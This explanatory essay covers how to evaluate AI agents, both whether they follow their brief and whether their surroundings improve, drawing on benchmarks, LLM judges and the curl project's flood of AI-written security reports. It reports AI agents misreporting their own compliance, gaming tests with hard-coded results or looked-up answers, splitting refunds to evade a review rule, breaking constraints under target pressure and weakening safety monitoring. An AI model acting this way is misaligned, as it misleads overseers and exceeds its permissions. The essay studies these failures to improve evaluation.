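# Measuring whether an AI agent follows its instructions and whether its surroundings improve

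## What does it mean to measure an agent's compliance and its effect on its arena?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. It calls tools such as a search engine or a payment system, changes files or records, and chooses each next step based on the results so far. Coding agents and customer-service agents are the most familiar kinds, but others gather research or operate desktop software by clicking and typing. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, contrast these systems with older models, which took an input and returned an output that an evaluator could compare with a reference answer. They argue that a single correct output from an agent proves nothing, because people depend on how the system behaves over time and under its constraints.

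Whoever deploys an agent gives it a brief, which consists of the instructions, rules and purpose it is to work under. A shop's brief might tell an agent to refund customers whose parcels never arrived, pass any refund above $100 to a supervisor, and keep customers coming back. The agent acts in an arena, which is the wider system around the task, including the other people and agents in it. An arena could be a clinic, a market or a software project. Many of the people in an arena never asked for the agent and may not know it is there.

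"Arena" is also the name of a company, formerly LMArena, that runs a well-known public leaderboard where users compare the answers of competing models. The sense meant here is unrelated to the company's name. It is closer to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's "action arena", which *The Elements of an Action Situation* describes as a situation together with the actors in it.

An evaluator can ask whether the agent did what its brief required and whether it improved the arena. Evidence on compliance comes mostly from the trace, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages. To judge the effect on the arena, the evaluator has to look at the arena itself, for example at whether patients recovered, faults stayed fixed or customers returned.

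### From action to lasting change

A chain of causes links what an agent does to any good that comes of it, and people who evaluate social programmes have drawn such chains for decades. Their standard diagram is the logic model, which runs from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impact. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004), a handbook for charities, uses the example of a family in South Carolina who want to visit relatives in Iowa over the December holidays. Their inputs include flight schedules and frequent-flyer miles. The activities are checking everyone's calendar and buying tickets, and the output is a ticket for each member of the family. The outcome is that they enjoy the holiday, and the impact is that the relatives are still on good terms years later.

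Suppose the family has an AI agent book its holiday. The agent does everything up to buying the tickets, and an evaluator can check that work the same afternoon. The evaluator can't tell until January whether the holiday went well, which also depends on the weather and the relatives.

Programme evaluators make the same distinction. The OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a reference work for development agencies, defines outputs as the products and services that result from an intervention, and notes that they are within the control of the team that carries it out. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs. Impacts are the higher-level effects that follow from the outcomes, and they may be good or bad, intended or not. At each step, the team has less control and other causes have more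 influence. Later effects also take longer to appear. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation allows one to three years for short-term outcomes and seven to ten for impact. Those periods suit social programmes. An agent that answers customers may show its effects within weeks, but they follow the same order.

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, by the physician Avedis Donabedian (1966, reprinted 2005), applied an older version of this idea to medicine by separating three things an assessor might examine. Structure is the setting, including the facilities, equipment and staff qualifications. Process is the care itself, including whether the doctor took a proper history and had good reason for the treatment. Outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival. For an agent, the model and the tools it can use correspond roughly to structure, and the trace records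 the process.

Donabedian thought that none of the three could replace the others. He called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of medical care but gave reasons to use them with care. Many factors besides care affect them, some take decades to appear, and a bad result does not show where the fault lay. Judgements of process are less stable and less final, but they may better show whether a doctor practised medicine properly. He also warned against separating means cleanly from ends, preferring an "unbroken chain" in which each end is the means to a further one. The warning applies to agents, since a repaired program is an end for the agent that repaired it and a means for the people who use it. An evaluator therefore has to choose which link in the chain to measure and be able to defend the choice.

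### Four terms

A behaviour metric measures what the agent did, such as the share of rules it followed, the number of steps it took, or the tools it called. An outcome metric measures what changed in the arena, such as how many patients recovered or how many faults users stopped encountering.

A proxy is a quantity that an evaluator measures in place of the one that matters, because it is cheaper or quicker to observe. For example, closed support tickets may serve as a proxy for solved problems. Proxies are hard to avoid, and the OECD/IsDB glossary says that an indicator is always approximate, however accurately it is measured. When people reward a proxy, it tends to become a worse measure of what it stood for, which is known as Goodhart's law.

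The counterfactual is what would have happened in the arena without the agent. People easily confuse it with the baseline, which is how things stood before the agent arrived. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients at a clinic kept their appointments last spring, and 70 of every 100 keep them this spring, when an agent sends reminders. The gain from the baseline is ten. But if the clinic also started opening on Saturdays this year, and that alone would have raised attendance to 68, the agent's effect is two. If attendance would have reached 75 without the agent, then the agent lowered it by five, perhaps because its messages annoyed people, even though attendance rose from last spring. In symbols, the effect is *Y*(with the agent) − *Y*(without it), where *Y* is attendance in the same clinic over the same weeks.

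Only one of those two quantities can be observed, so evaluators have to estimate the other, most convincingly with a randomised trial. Under the OECD/IsDB definition, attribution concerns how far an observed change is due to the intervention after accounting for other influences, so evaluators do not need to show that the agent was the only cause.

### What benchmarks call an outcome

The word "outcome" is likely to confuse readers who bring these definitions to the technical literature. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the outcome as the final state of the test environment when the agent stops. In its example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

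A test that looks for that reservation is a final-state check. It is useful because it catches an agent that reports success without having achieved it. In the Kellogg family's chain, though, a reservation is an output, like the tickets, and comes two links before the family's good relations. The check therefore measures what the agent produced, but not whether anyone was better off.

The narrower use is common. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) asks evaluators to report "outcome metrics", meaning whether the agent solved the task, alongside "process metrics", such as how much computation it used and what risks it ran. Both kinds of metric concern the agent and its task, so an evaluator could follow this sensible advice fully and learn nothing about the arena. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) likewise groups success rates and output quality as outcome-oriented measures and contrasts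 them with measures of procedure.

Business terms can also obscure whether an agent improved its surroundings. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) proposes eleven metrics, including return on investment, and reports that the best of four agent designs completed 88.8% of its goals. These figures come from a simulation across five domains, so they can rank the designs under the simulation's assumptions but don't measure the effect on any real business.

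Software gives the clearest case. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests agents on real fault reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent passes if its patch makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) calls this criterion outcome-focused and objects that it ignores how the agent worked. A developer may have told the agent to find the fault by a particular method, and the tests cannot show whether it did. They also cannot show whether the project's maintainers would accept the patch, or whether they now spend less time on faults. A check of the final state therefore measures the agent's immediate result, but not its conduct or its effect on the arena.

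### Four combinations of compliance and effect

An evaluator who measures both the agent's compliance and its effect on the arena can sort cases into a grid. In the columns, "better" means that the arena is better than it would have been without the agent.

| | Arena better | Arena no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent followed its brief** | Nothing is evidently at fault | Suspect the brief |
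| **Agent did not follow its brief** | Suspect luck, or initiative that nobody authorised | Suspect the agent |

Teachers already use a similar grid. The IRIS Center's *Evaluating the Relation Between Outcomes and Fidelity*, training material from Vanderbilt University, crosses pupils' progress with fidelity, the degree to which the teacher carried out a method as its designers intended. When fidelity is high, it advises teachers to continue the method if progress is good and change it if progress is poor. When fidelity is low, its advice is less definite because the cause of the result is unclear. It is too generous in letting a teacher credit the method whenever fidelity is high and pupils improve, since pupils also improve because they get older and have other lessons. Compliance and a rising score do not put a case in the top left cell until someone has accounted for what would have happened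 anyway.

The top right cell is the least intuitive, because it is easy to assume that an obedient agent is effective. Donabedian reports a medical parallel in which doctors treated a congenitally dislocated hip by fixing the joint in a set position. This counted as good medicine for white patients, but it could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle. The doctors had followed the standard of care, but the standard did not suit the way these patients lived. An evaluator who sees a similar result should also question the measurement before rewriting the brief. Tom Kratochwill, an educational psychologist interviewed by the IRIS Center, points out that when a programme is carried out faithfully but shows no progress, the chosen measures may have missed progress that did occur.

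Anthropic gives an example that arguably fits the bottom left cell. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's earlier models, was taking a test that simulates airline customer service. It found a loophole in the airline's booking policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. The test marked this as a failure, but the model may not have broken its brief, because the loophole was in the policy itself. It is also debatable whether the arena improved. The customer gained, but the airline is part of the arena too, and it might not want every customer to use the loophole. Cases in this cell need a closer look to distinguish a lucky error, which will probably not recur, from deliberate initiative, which might. If it was initiative, the people who wrote the brief have to decide whether they want it.

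In the bottom right cell, the agent is the obvious explanation for the failure, but the brief may also be at fault, because it has not been tested. *Linking Fidelity of Implementation to Outcomes in Real-World Settings*, guidance from the American social-policy research organisation MDRC, uses the phrase "true test" only for evaluations in which fidelity was high. The distinction goes back at least to the sociologist Edward Suchman, whose model is set out in *Evaluation Research* (Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland, 1976). In that model, an activity should start a causal process that produces the desired effect. The programme has failed if the activity never starts the process, and the theory behind the programme has failed if the process runs but the effect does not follow. A bad agent resembles the first kind of failure and a bad brief the second, though the match is loose because staff can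 carry out a programme exactly as instructed and still not start the process.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe a case in which evaluators needed both measures to interpret the result. A county in Florida set up a service to coordinate care for patients leaving state mental hospitals, and after two years evaluators compared the county with a similar one that had no such service. Only 36.3% of patients in the county with the service had contact with a community agency within a month of discharge, against 81.3% in the other county. More patients also went back to hospital in the county with the service, 46.9% against 38.5%. Because the coordination had largely not happened, the readmission rates are little evidence of what coordination would achieve. A comparison of two counties is weak evidence anyway, but an evaluator who had only the readmission rates would have mistaken them for evidence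 that coordinated care does not work.

Placing a case in the grid takes two scores, because a compliance score gives only the row and an outcome score gives only the column. Combining them into one index is worse than reporting either alone, since the index can hide both the row and the column. If an evaluator scores compliance and benefit from 0 to 100 and averages them, an agent with 90 for compliance and 30 for benefit gets 60, and so does an agent with 30 for compliance and 90 for benefit. The first probably needs new instructions and the second needs supervision. Different weights would only change which pairs of agents get the same score.

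Even two separate averages can fail to show how many cases fall in each cell. If an agent followed its brief in 80% of cases and left things better in 80%, it could have done both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of cases. At 80%, every improvement came from following the brief, while at 60%, a fifth of all cases were improvements that came from breaking it. Where the effects show up case by case, as with refunds or repairs, evaluators can record both results for each case and count the cells. Where the effect belongs to a whole clinic or market, they can compare sites instead, and MDRC suggest testing whether the benefits are larger where fidelity was stronger. Such comparisons are still scarce in health research, according to *Exploring fidelity and its influence on effectiveness* (2025), a study of a programme to improve maternal and child care in Mozambique.

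## How is compliance with a brief measured?

To score compliance, an evaluator has to turn the brief into statements that are true or false of a given run. This is easy for the refund agent's rule about supervisors, because the trace includes the amount of each refund. A short program can find every refund above $100 and check that a supervisor approved it first. Checking the rule about missing parcels also requires delivery records, because a customer may report a parcel as lost when it has been delivered. Keeping customers coming back is a purpose, and an evaluator can't tell from the trace of one conversation whether the agent served it.

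An agent can also follow a rule literally and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the shop owes a customer $180 and the agent pays two refunds of $90. The program finds no refund above $100 and passes the run, though the shop presumably wanted a person to review large payments. The evaluator can catch this by adding up the refunds for each order, but only if someone has thought of the trick beforehand.

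### From a brief to a checklist

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checks of this kind as yes-or-no questions for agents that research answers online. One task was to find how many points Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen made a famous remark. Twelve questions covered the agent's method, such as whether it opened a source on the season's calendar and whether it added up the points with code. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's work) read the whole trace and answered the questions. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and evaluators can give more weight to riskier omissions.

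An agent running on GPT-4.1 found the right total but added it up without the code tool. Because that step was weighted heavily, the agent scored 84 out of 100; with equal weights it would have scored 92. The same agent running on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the total wrong. Three of the twelve checklist questions asked whether the agent had named the right race or the right drivers, and GPT-4.1-mini failed one of them. Such questions are a weakness in the checklist because they measure ability as well as compliance. An evaluator who wants to separate the two should score these questions as part of the answer's correctness.

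Writing the checks forces people to decide what the brief means. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should handle unusual cases, and that a set of tests settles the question. But unless someone also writes that decision into the brief, the evaluator will mark the agent against an interpretation the agent was never given.

### Final-state checks

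Much of the evidence on rule-keeping comes from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) describes a simulation in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent works under a written policy, talks to the customer, and uses tools to read or change a database. The tasks cover airline, retail and telecom service, and in the telecom tasks the customer also has tools. Each task specifies the result that a correct run should produce. In many tasks the policy requires the agent to refuse the request, so the database should not change. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline or retail run passes if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer everything essential.

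This kind of check takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but it can't distinguish two runs that reach the same state by different routes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 1,368 retail runs for breaches of general rules that the benchmark does not score. In three runs, the agent made two changes to an order in the reverse of the sequence required by the policy, but still received full marks because the final database state was correct. The retail scoring also doesn't test whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before acting.

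*Soteria* (2026) reports a more elaborate case. A customer asked an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two airline reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown. The benchmark gave full credit, but *Soteria* counts both the upgrade and the missing check as violations. The missing check is harder to defend than the upgrade, which is debatable because a matching database suggests that the benchmark's reference solution includes it. If so, two groups of experts have interpreted the same policy differently.

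A benchmark can also leave most of a policy untested. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used two LLM judges to examine the 50 airline tasks in tau3-bench, the successor to tau2-bench, and estimated that the tasks test only 31% to 46% of the policy's items. An agent with a perfect score might still break any of the other items.

### Rule checks on the trace

A program that reads the trace can test things a final-state check cannot, such as the order of steps and the choice of tools. It needs a precise rule, and it must read the trace correctly, which is easy to get wrong. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) re-examined the labels on 1,980 published runs of the original tau-bench. The program that produced the labels matched each tool call to its result by an identifier, but most runs reused an identifier, so the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results. A faulty program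 repeats the same mistake every time, so consistent results don't show that it is correct.

The largest set of trace checks on instructions about how to work comes from *The Compliance Gap*, which covers 2,031 runs in 13 experiments. In the main experiment, six models each had to check 50 files and could read them one by one or process them in a batch with a tool. The study used the log to measure what share of the files each agent had read individually, and recorded whether the agent's text claimed that it had followed the procedure. The compliance gap is the rate of claimed compliance minus the rate of actual compliance. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten runs and followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. Under the default wording, all six models had an actual compliance rate of 0%.

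That 0% is easy to overinterpret because the paper gives the default wording as "check these files", which by itself prescribes no method. When the request included "do NOT batch read", compliance was 90% or higher for four of the models, 10% for Llama 3.3 70B, and still 0% for GPT-4o. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single mid-run correction fixed all 30 default-wording runs in which the researcher tried it. The models were also already old when the study appeared in May 2026. The experiment shows that agents may claim to have followed a procedure when they haven't, but it doesn't establish a general rate.

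Compliance varied widely between kinds of task. Agents recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of the runs that required it. They found and masked personal data before analysing a file in only 4% of the runs that required that, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. *The Compliance Gap* attributes the difference to training that rewards text that looks helpful, whether or not the agent followed the procedure. The results fit that explanation, but none of the experiments varied how the large models were trained.

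### What LLM judges miss

Few deployed services have a reference answer for every conversation, so many companies ask an LLM judge to read the transcript and decide whether the agent did well. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how far such verdicts can replace a benchmark's own scoring. Two models attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, three times each under four sets of safeguards, which gave 2,160 runs. Im then scored every run in four ways:

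- the benchmark's native scoring, which is mainly a final-state check;
- an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, that read the conversation and the tool calls;
- the same judge with the policy document added;
- a rule check that compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

When the judge scored the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs. The judge was more lenient in nearly all the disagreements, passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed. To find out which was right, two people labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the runs, without seeing the automatic scores. When these runs were weighted to represent the full set, native scoring matched the human labels 82% of the time and the judge matched them 58% of the time. Answering "correct"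 for every run would have matched them 57% of the time.

The most serious errors were forbidden writes, where the agent changed the database although the policy required it to refuse. The labelled runs included 11 of these, and the judge passed 10 or all 11, depending on how much of the transcript it received and whether it had the policy. Im then tried stronger judges with full transcripts. The table shows how each evaluator treated the 11 forbidden writes and the 55 runs that the annotators found correct in every respect.

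| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The rule check's perfect record is unsurprising, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if the agent had made a change where the task called for none, which is exactly what the check detects. It did much worse at detecting wrong decisions about changing the database in general, catching 24 of the 53 runs that the annotators marked as wrong. In most of the others, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The check also requires someone to specify in advance which requests call for a change.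 A company could do that for each type of request at modest cost, and would then catch a class of error that its judge may miss.

The judges' failures are the more worrying result, and they don't depend on any definition. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the policy, it caught every forbidden write but also marked nearly three quarters of the correct runs as failures. An evaluator who switches to a better model or adds a document to the prompt may therefore change how strict the judge is without making it more accurate. These results come from one company's models and one basic prompt, so another judge might do better, but its owner would need human labels to know.

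A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. Some of Im's safeguards used a model to approve each change before the agent made it, and they did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. In two runs that Im traced, the checking model rejected valid requests because its summary of the conversation omitted the order's status or the step where the customer proved their identity.

Language models are more useful for searching large numbers of logs for behaviour that a person should check. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They then used language models to search logs from four of the benchmarks for specified kinds of behaviour. They found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and others had written plausible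 results into their code to pass the tests. On two benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks.

The search also showed that a score of zero reveals little about how an agent failed. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details while failing the task. Some agents booked flights with the wrong card. Other faults were in the tests. One ready-made agent for tau-bench included real test questions in its worked examples, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs. They checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which shows how often a flag was right but not how much the search missed.

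### Human labels and ambiguous policies

Human judgement is the usual standard for testing the other methods, but people need the right evidence. For *The Compliance Gap*, nine people read only what agents had written and tried to tell which had followed their instructions. Fifteen of the items came from compliant runs, and the majority identified none of them correctly. Language models that read the same text did somewhat better, on average placing 40% to 53% of items in the correct one of three categories, compared with about 33% for guessing. A program that read the tool log was right at least 95% of the time. The paper's proof that no reader can recover the gap from text alone assumes that the hidden part of the agent's behaviour is statistically independent of what it wrote. An evaluator who has the log should use it whether or not that assumption holds.

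Im's two annotators found policy compliance hard to judge, even though they had the policy, the transcript and the changes to the database. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The annotators' kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly and 0.31 on whether it had complied with the policy, even after they had met to align their criteria and redone the policy labels. They had agreed to call a run compliant if its final state complied, so even these labels give little information about skipped steps. All four automatic methods matched the final policy labels less often than labeling every run compliant would.

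Part of the trouble may lie in the policies. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) checks the airline and retail policies of tau2-bench clause by clause for cases that a clause does not cover and for rules that are clear separately but unclear together. It identifies 17 places where a competent agent could defend more than one course of action. In one, a passenger with a basic economy ticket may not change flights but may upgrade to another cabin, and passengers in other cabins may change flights. The policy leaves open whether a passenger may upgrade and then change flights.

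The benchmark accepts one answer per task, so it marks the other defensible reading as an error. This affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of attempts at those tasks and 65% of attempts at the rest, while two other models did only about five points worse on the affected tasks. Harder tasks would not normally lower the strongest model's score the most, so Cao concludes that the scores partly reflect whether a model's habits match an annotator's unstated preference. Tau3-bench revised all seven tasks but did not change the policy. Two of them depend on the upgrade question, and the correct answer is now to allow the upgrade route in one and refuse it in the other. The retail policy also had gaps, but the software blocked the disputed actions, so agents could not exploit them.

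These cases show why an evaluator should score compliance with a brief's wording and with its purpose separately. The upgrade route breaks no clause, but it may defeat the purpose, depending on why the airline restricts cheap tickets. If the airline discounts them because the passenger gives up flexibility, a passenger who pays for the upgrade has bought that flexibility back. If it wants those seats to stay filled on particular flights, the route undermines the rule. The trace cannot show which reason the airline had, so the evaluator has to ask whoever wrote the brief, then either put the answer into the policy or accept both courses of action as correct.

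### Compliance under pressure

An agent that usually follows its rules may break them when they keep it from meeting a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models in scenarios where a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models had a rate of 25% or more. Some models later rated their own actions in these runs as unethical.

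Each scenario had two versions. In one, the agent was explicitly told to achieve the result, and in the other, it was only under pressure to perform well. An agent that breaks a rule when ordered to deliver a result may have a bad brief, while one that does so without such an order has made the choice itself. The scenarios were designed to tempt agents to break rules, so the rates don't predict how often agents do so in ordinary work. But testing how an agent handles conflicts between rules and targets requires scenarios that contain them.

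Agents can also fail to comply without being under pressure. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### Repeated runs and joint success

Language models can respond differently to the same request, so one good run is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*^*k*. At 0.9 per run, the chance of eight successes in a row is about 0.43.

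Evaluators usually use a measure called pass^k to estimate the chance that an agent will succeed *k* times in a row. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. It treats this as the chance that eight users in a row would have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17% (0.8^8). With ten runs, pass^8 can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and a ninth success would raise it from 2.2% to 20%. Reliably estimating the chance of eight successes in a row therefore takes many more than ten runs.

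Multiplying an agent's average success rate by itself can underestimate how often it succeeds on every attempt at a task. *Beyond Task Completion* ran each task in the original tau-bench four times, and GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its retail runs. If every task were equally hard, it would have succeeded all four times on about 39% of them. The actual figure was 58%, because the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. When failures are concentrated this way, a company may be able to identify the difficult requests and send them to a person.

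*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of results from consistency of the path taken and of the resources used, and notes that a varying path makes compliance harder to audit. For example, an agent that reaches the right result every time may still skip an identity check on every fifth run.

Separate rates for task success and rule-keeping don't show how often an agent achieves both, and the same is true of separate averages for compliance and benefit. An agent that completes the task in 80% of runs and keeps all the rules in 85% may have done both in anywhere from 65% to 80% of runs. The joint rate is 65% if no run both fails the task and breaks a rule, and 68% if task success and rule-keeping are independent. Evaluators therefore have to count the runs that achieved both and report that rate as well.

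*Beyond Task Completion* did this for three models and found that 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking the policy or misinforming the customer. The share of tasks on which a model succeeded in all four attempts ranged from 18% to 58%, depending on the model and the type of task. It fell to between 2% and 24% when runs with violations no longer counted as successes, and the ranking of the models changed. An LLM judge, GPT-5, identified the violations using the policy and the reference answers. Im's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a strong judge given a policy can be much too strict, so the true drop may be smaller. A manual analysis of 131 cases in the paper also found that some of the apparent successes and failures came from faults in the benchmark.

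*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to report such measures separately, without a composite score, and to set minimum results before testing begins. That is good advice, but an agent could meet minimums of 80% for success and 85% for rule-keeping while managing both in only 65% of runs. The share of runs that achieve both therefore needs its own minimum, whether or not rule-keeping should outrank results.

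## What counts as an improvement in the arena?

Whether an agent has improved its arena depends on choices made before any measurement, and reasonable people may choose differently.

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to assign appointments, and a good trial has shown how long patients would have waited without it. The figures here are invented.

| How patients book | Patients | Average wait without the agent | Average wait with the agent |
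|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 800 | 10 days | 6 days |
| By phone | 200 | 12 days | 20 days |
| All patients | 1,000 | 10.4 days | 8.8 days |

The average wait fell by 1.6 days, so an evaluator who judges the clinic by that average will call this an improvement, but one who thinks that no group of patients should end up waiting longer will say that the agent made things worse. Both positions are defensible, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right. Online patients waited 3,200 fewer days in total and phone patients waited 1,600 more, so the agent did more good than harm unless a day's delay for a phone patient matters more than twice as much as a day saved for an online patient. It might well matter that much if the people who phone are older or sicker.

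### Choices to make before measuring

The table covers only the clinic's own patients. If the agent shortened the online queue by sending difficult cases to a nearby hospital, the hospital's patients would be worse off. An effect like this on people who don't use the agent is called a spillover. Measuring a wider area catches more spillovers, but further from the agent, other causes have more influence and the data often belong to someone else. One workable compromise is to measure the main outcome where the agent works and keep a few simpler measures for the neighbours it is most likely to affect.

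The evaluator also has to decide whose interests count within that boundary. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that agents acting for well-resourced users could monopolise scarce goods such as appointment slots. Each agent would be serving its own user well, so an evaluator who surveyed only those users would record a success and miss the people who could no longer get an appointment. The paper suggests that the booking platform's operator could cap how many slots each agent takes, but the operator would first have to count the people who lost out.

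Whether the arena seems to improve can also depend on how long the evaluator measures it. A shop's agent that gives refunds generously may please customers this month but attract fraudulent claims by the next. An evaluator who hasn't set the end date in advance can stop when the figures look best, perhaps without meaning to.

Some harms are serious enough that no gain in the main outcome should make up for them. Evaluators track these with guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while the target improves. The clinic might require that no group's average wait exceed 14 days and that staff overtime not rise. In the table, the phone patients' 20-day wait would break the first limit whatever happened to the overall average. But too many guardrails produce false alarms. If an evaluator tracks 20 unrelated guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of evaluations of a harmless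 agent will set off at least one. It is better to choose a few and decide beforehand how large a decline would matter.

The organisation that deploys the agent usually makes these decisions by default, since it pays for the evaluation and holds the data. It also has a reason to draw the boundary tightly around the people it serves. It can partly correct for this by consulting those who would be left worse off, such as the clinic's phone patients and receptionists. It can also write its choices down before anyone sees the results, because a boundary drawn afterwards can be made to fit almost any conclusion.

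### The case of curl

The software project curl, whose maintainers have publicly described how AI affected their work, shows how much these choices matter. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. A small team checks every report of a security flaw, or vulnerability. Most of the AI in this case was tools that people used to search for flaws and write reports, so it is evidence about AI's effect on an arena more than about agents acting alone.

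From 2019 the curl project paid a bounty to people who reported real vulnerabilities. The scheme cost over $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In the scheme's earlier years, Stenberg says, the team confirmed more than 15% of reports. From 2025 the share fell below 5%, and much of the rest was what he calls "AI slop". *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report from May 2025 that looked credible. Its record of a debugging session was fake, and the function it described did not exist in curl.

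Disproving such reports took a lot of time. In one week, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (20 December 2025), the team received 12 reports through HackerOne, its reporting platform, and confirmed none of them. Some good reports came in by other routes, but Stenberg felt he had done nothing except deal with security reports. The project ended the bounty in January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to submit made-up reports. AI was also helping the project at the time. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg had used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed.

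Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16%. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was more than double that of earlier years, and nearly all of them involved AI. Within a few months, the project had ended the bounty and changed its reporting platform twice, and the reporters' tools had improved. We therefore can't tell from these figures which change raised the share.

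Neither the number of reports nor the share confirmed is enough to tell whether curl was better off. Judged by number alone, the burden grew in both years, even though most of the extra reports were worthless in 2025 and many were good in 2026. Someone who looked only at the share confirmed would have concluded that the trouble was over by April.

Together, the two show that the number of reports that failed the test rose by at least two thirds, even though their share fell. If 100 reports arrived over some period in 2025, fewer than five would have been vulnerabilities. Over a period of the same length in spring 2026, about 200 would have arrived, including 30 to 32 vulnerabilities and almost 170 reports that were not. Many of those were still useful, since Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug. A confirmed vulnerability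 also takes more work than a false one that is easy to dismiss, because the team has to write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory.

The share confirmed also depends on what the team counts as a vulnerability. In November, OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. The team confirmed five, or 11%, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

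The project had raised its bar for the lowest grade of vulnerability since April, which may explain some of the apparent decline. Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but called things vulnerabilities far too readily. He also observed that AI tends to find problems no user has run into. These bugs are real, but fixing them may make no difference to anyone.

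The number of flaws fixed might seem a better guide, since it is closer to what users need. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record according to Stenberg's *Release presentation* (2026). Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the October release would fix 22. By late 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. One of the October flaws was the first since 2023 that the team had rated "high". It could in principle have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the same OSS Scanner that later sent the 45 mostly trivial findings.

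A plain count gives that flaw the same weight as one that almost nobody could trigger. The count also rises whenever people search harder, so a higher count could mean that the code is becoming safer or that it had more flaws than anyone knew. Users would want to know how many attacks the fixes prevented, which no count of reports or patches can measure.

The fourth indicator is the number of hours maintainers work, and the evidence for it is mostly personal testimony. Stenberg normally works 50 hours a week on curl. In May, when more than one report was arriving per day, he wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

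The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month of July. Stenberg says relief came within days. The maintainers reviewed new features that had been waiting, filled gaps in the documentation, and returned to parts of the code they had neglected. Handling reports had kept them from this work, none of which would have appeared in a count of security fixes. When the pause ended, Stenberg knew of no serious harm from it but said it was too early to be sure.

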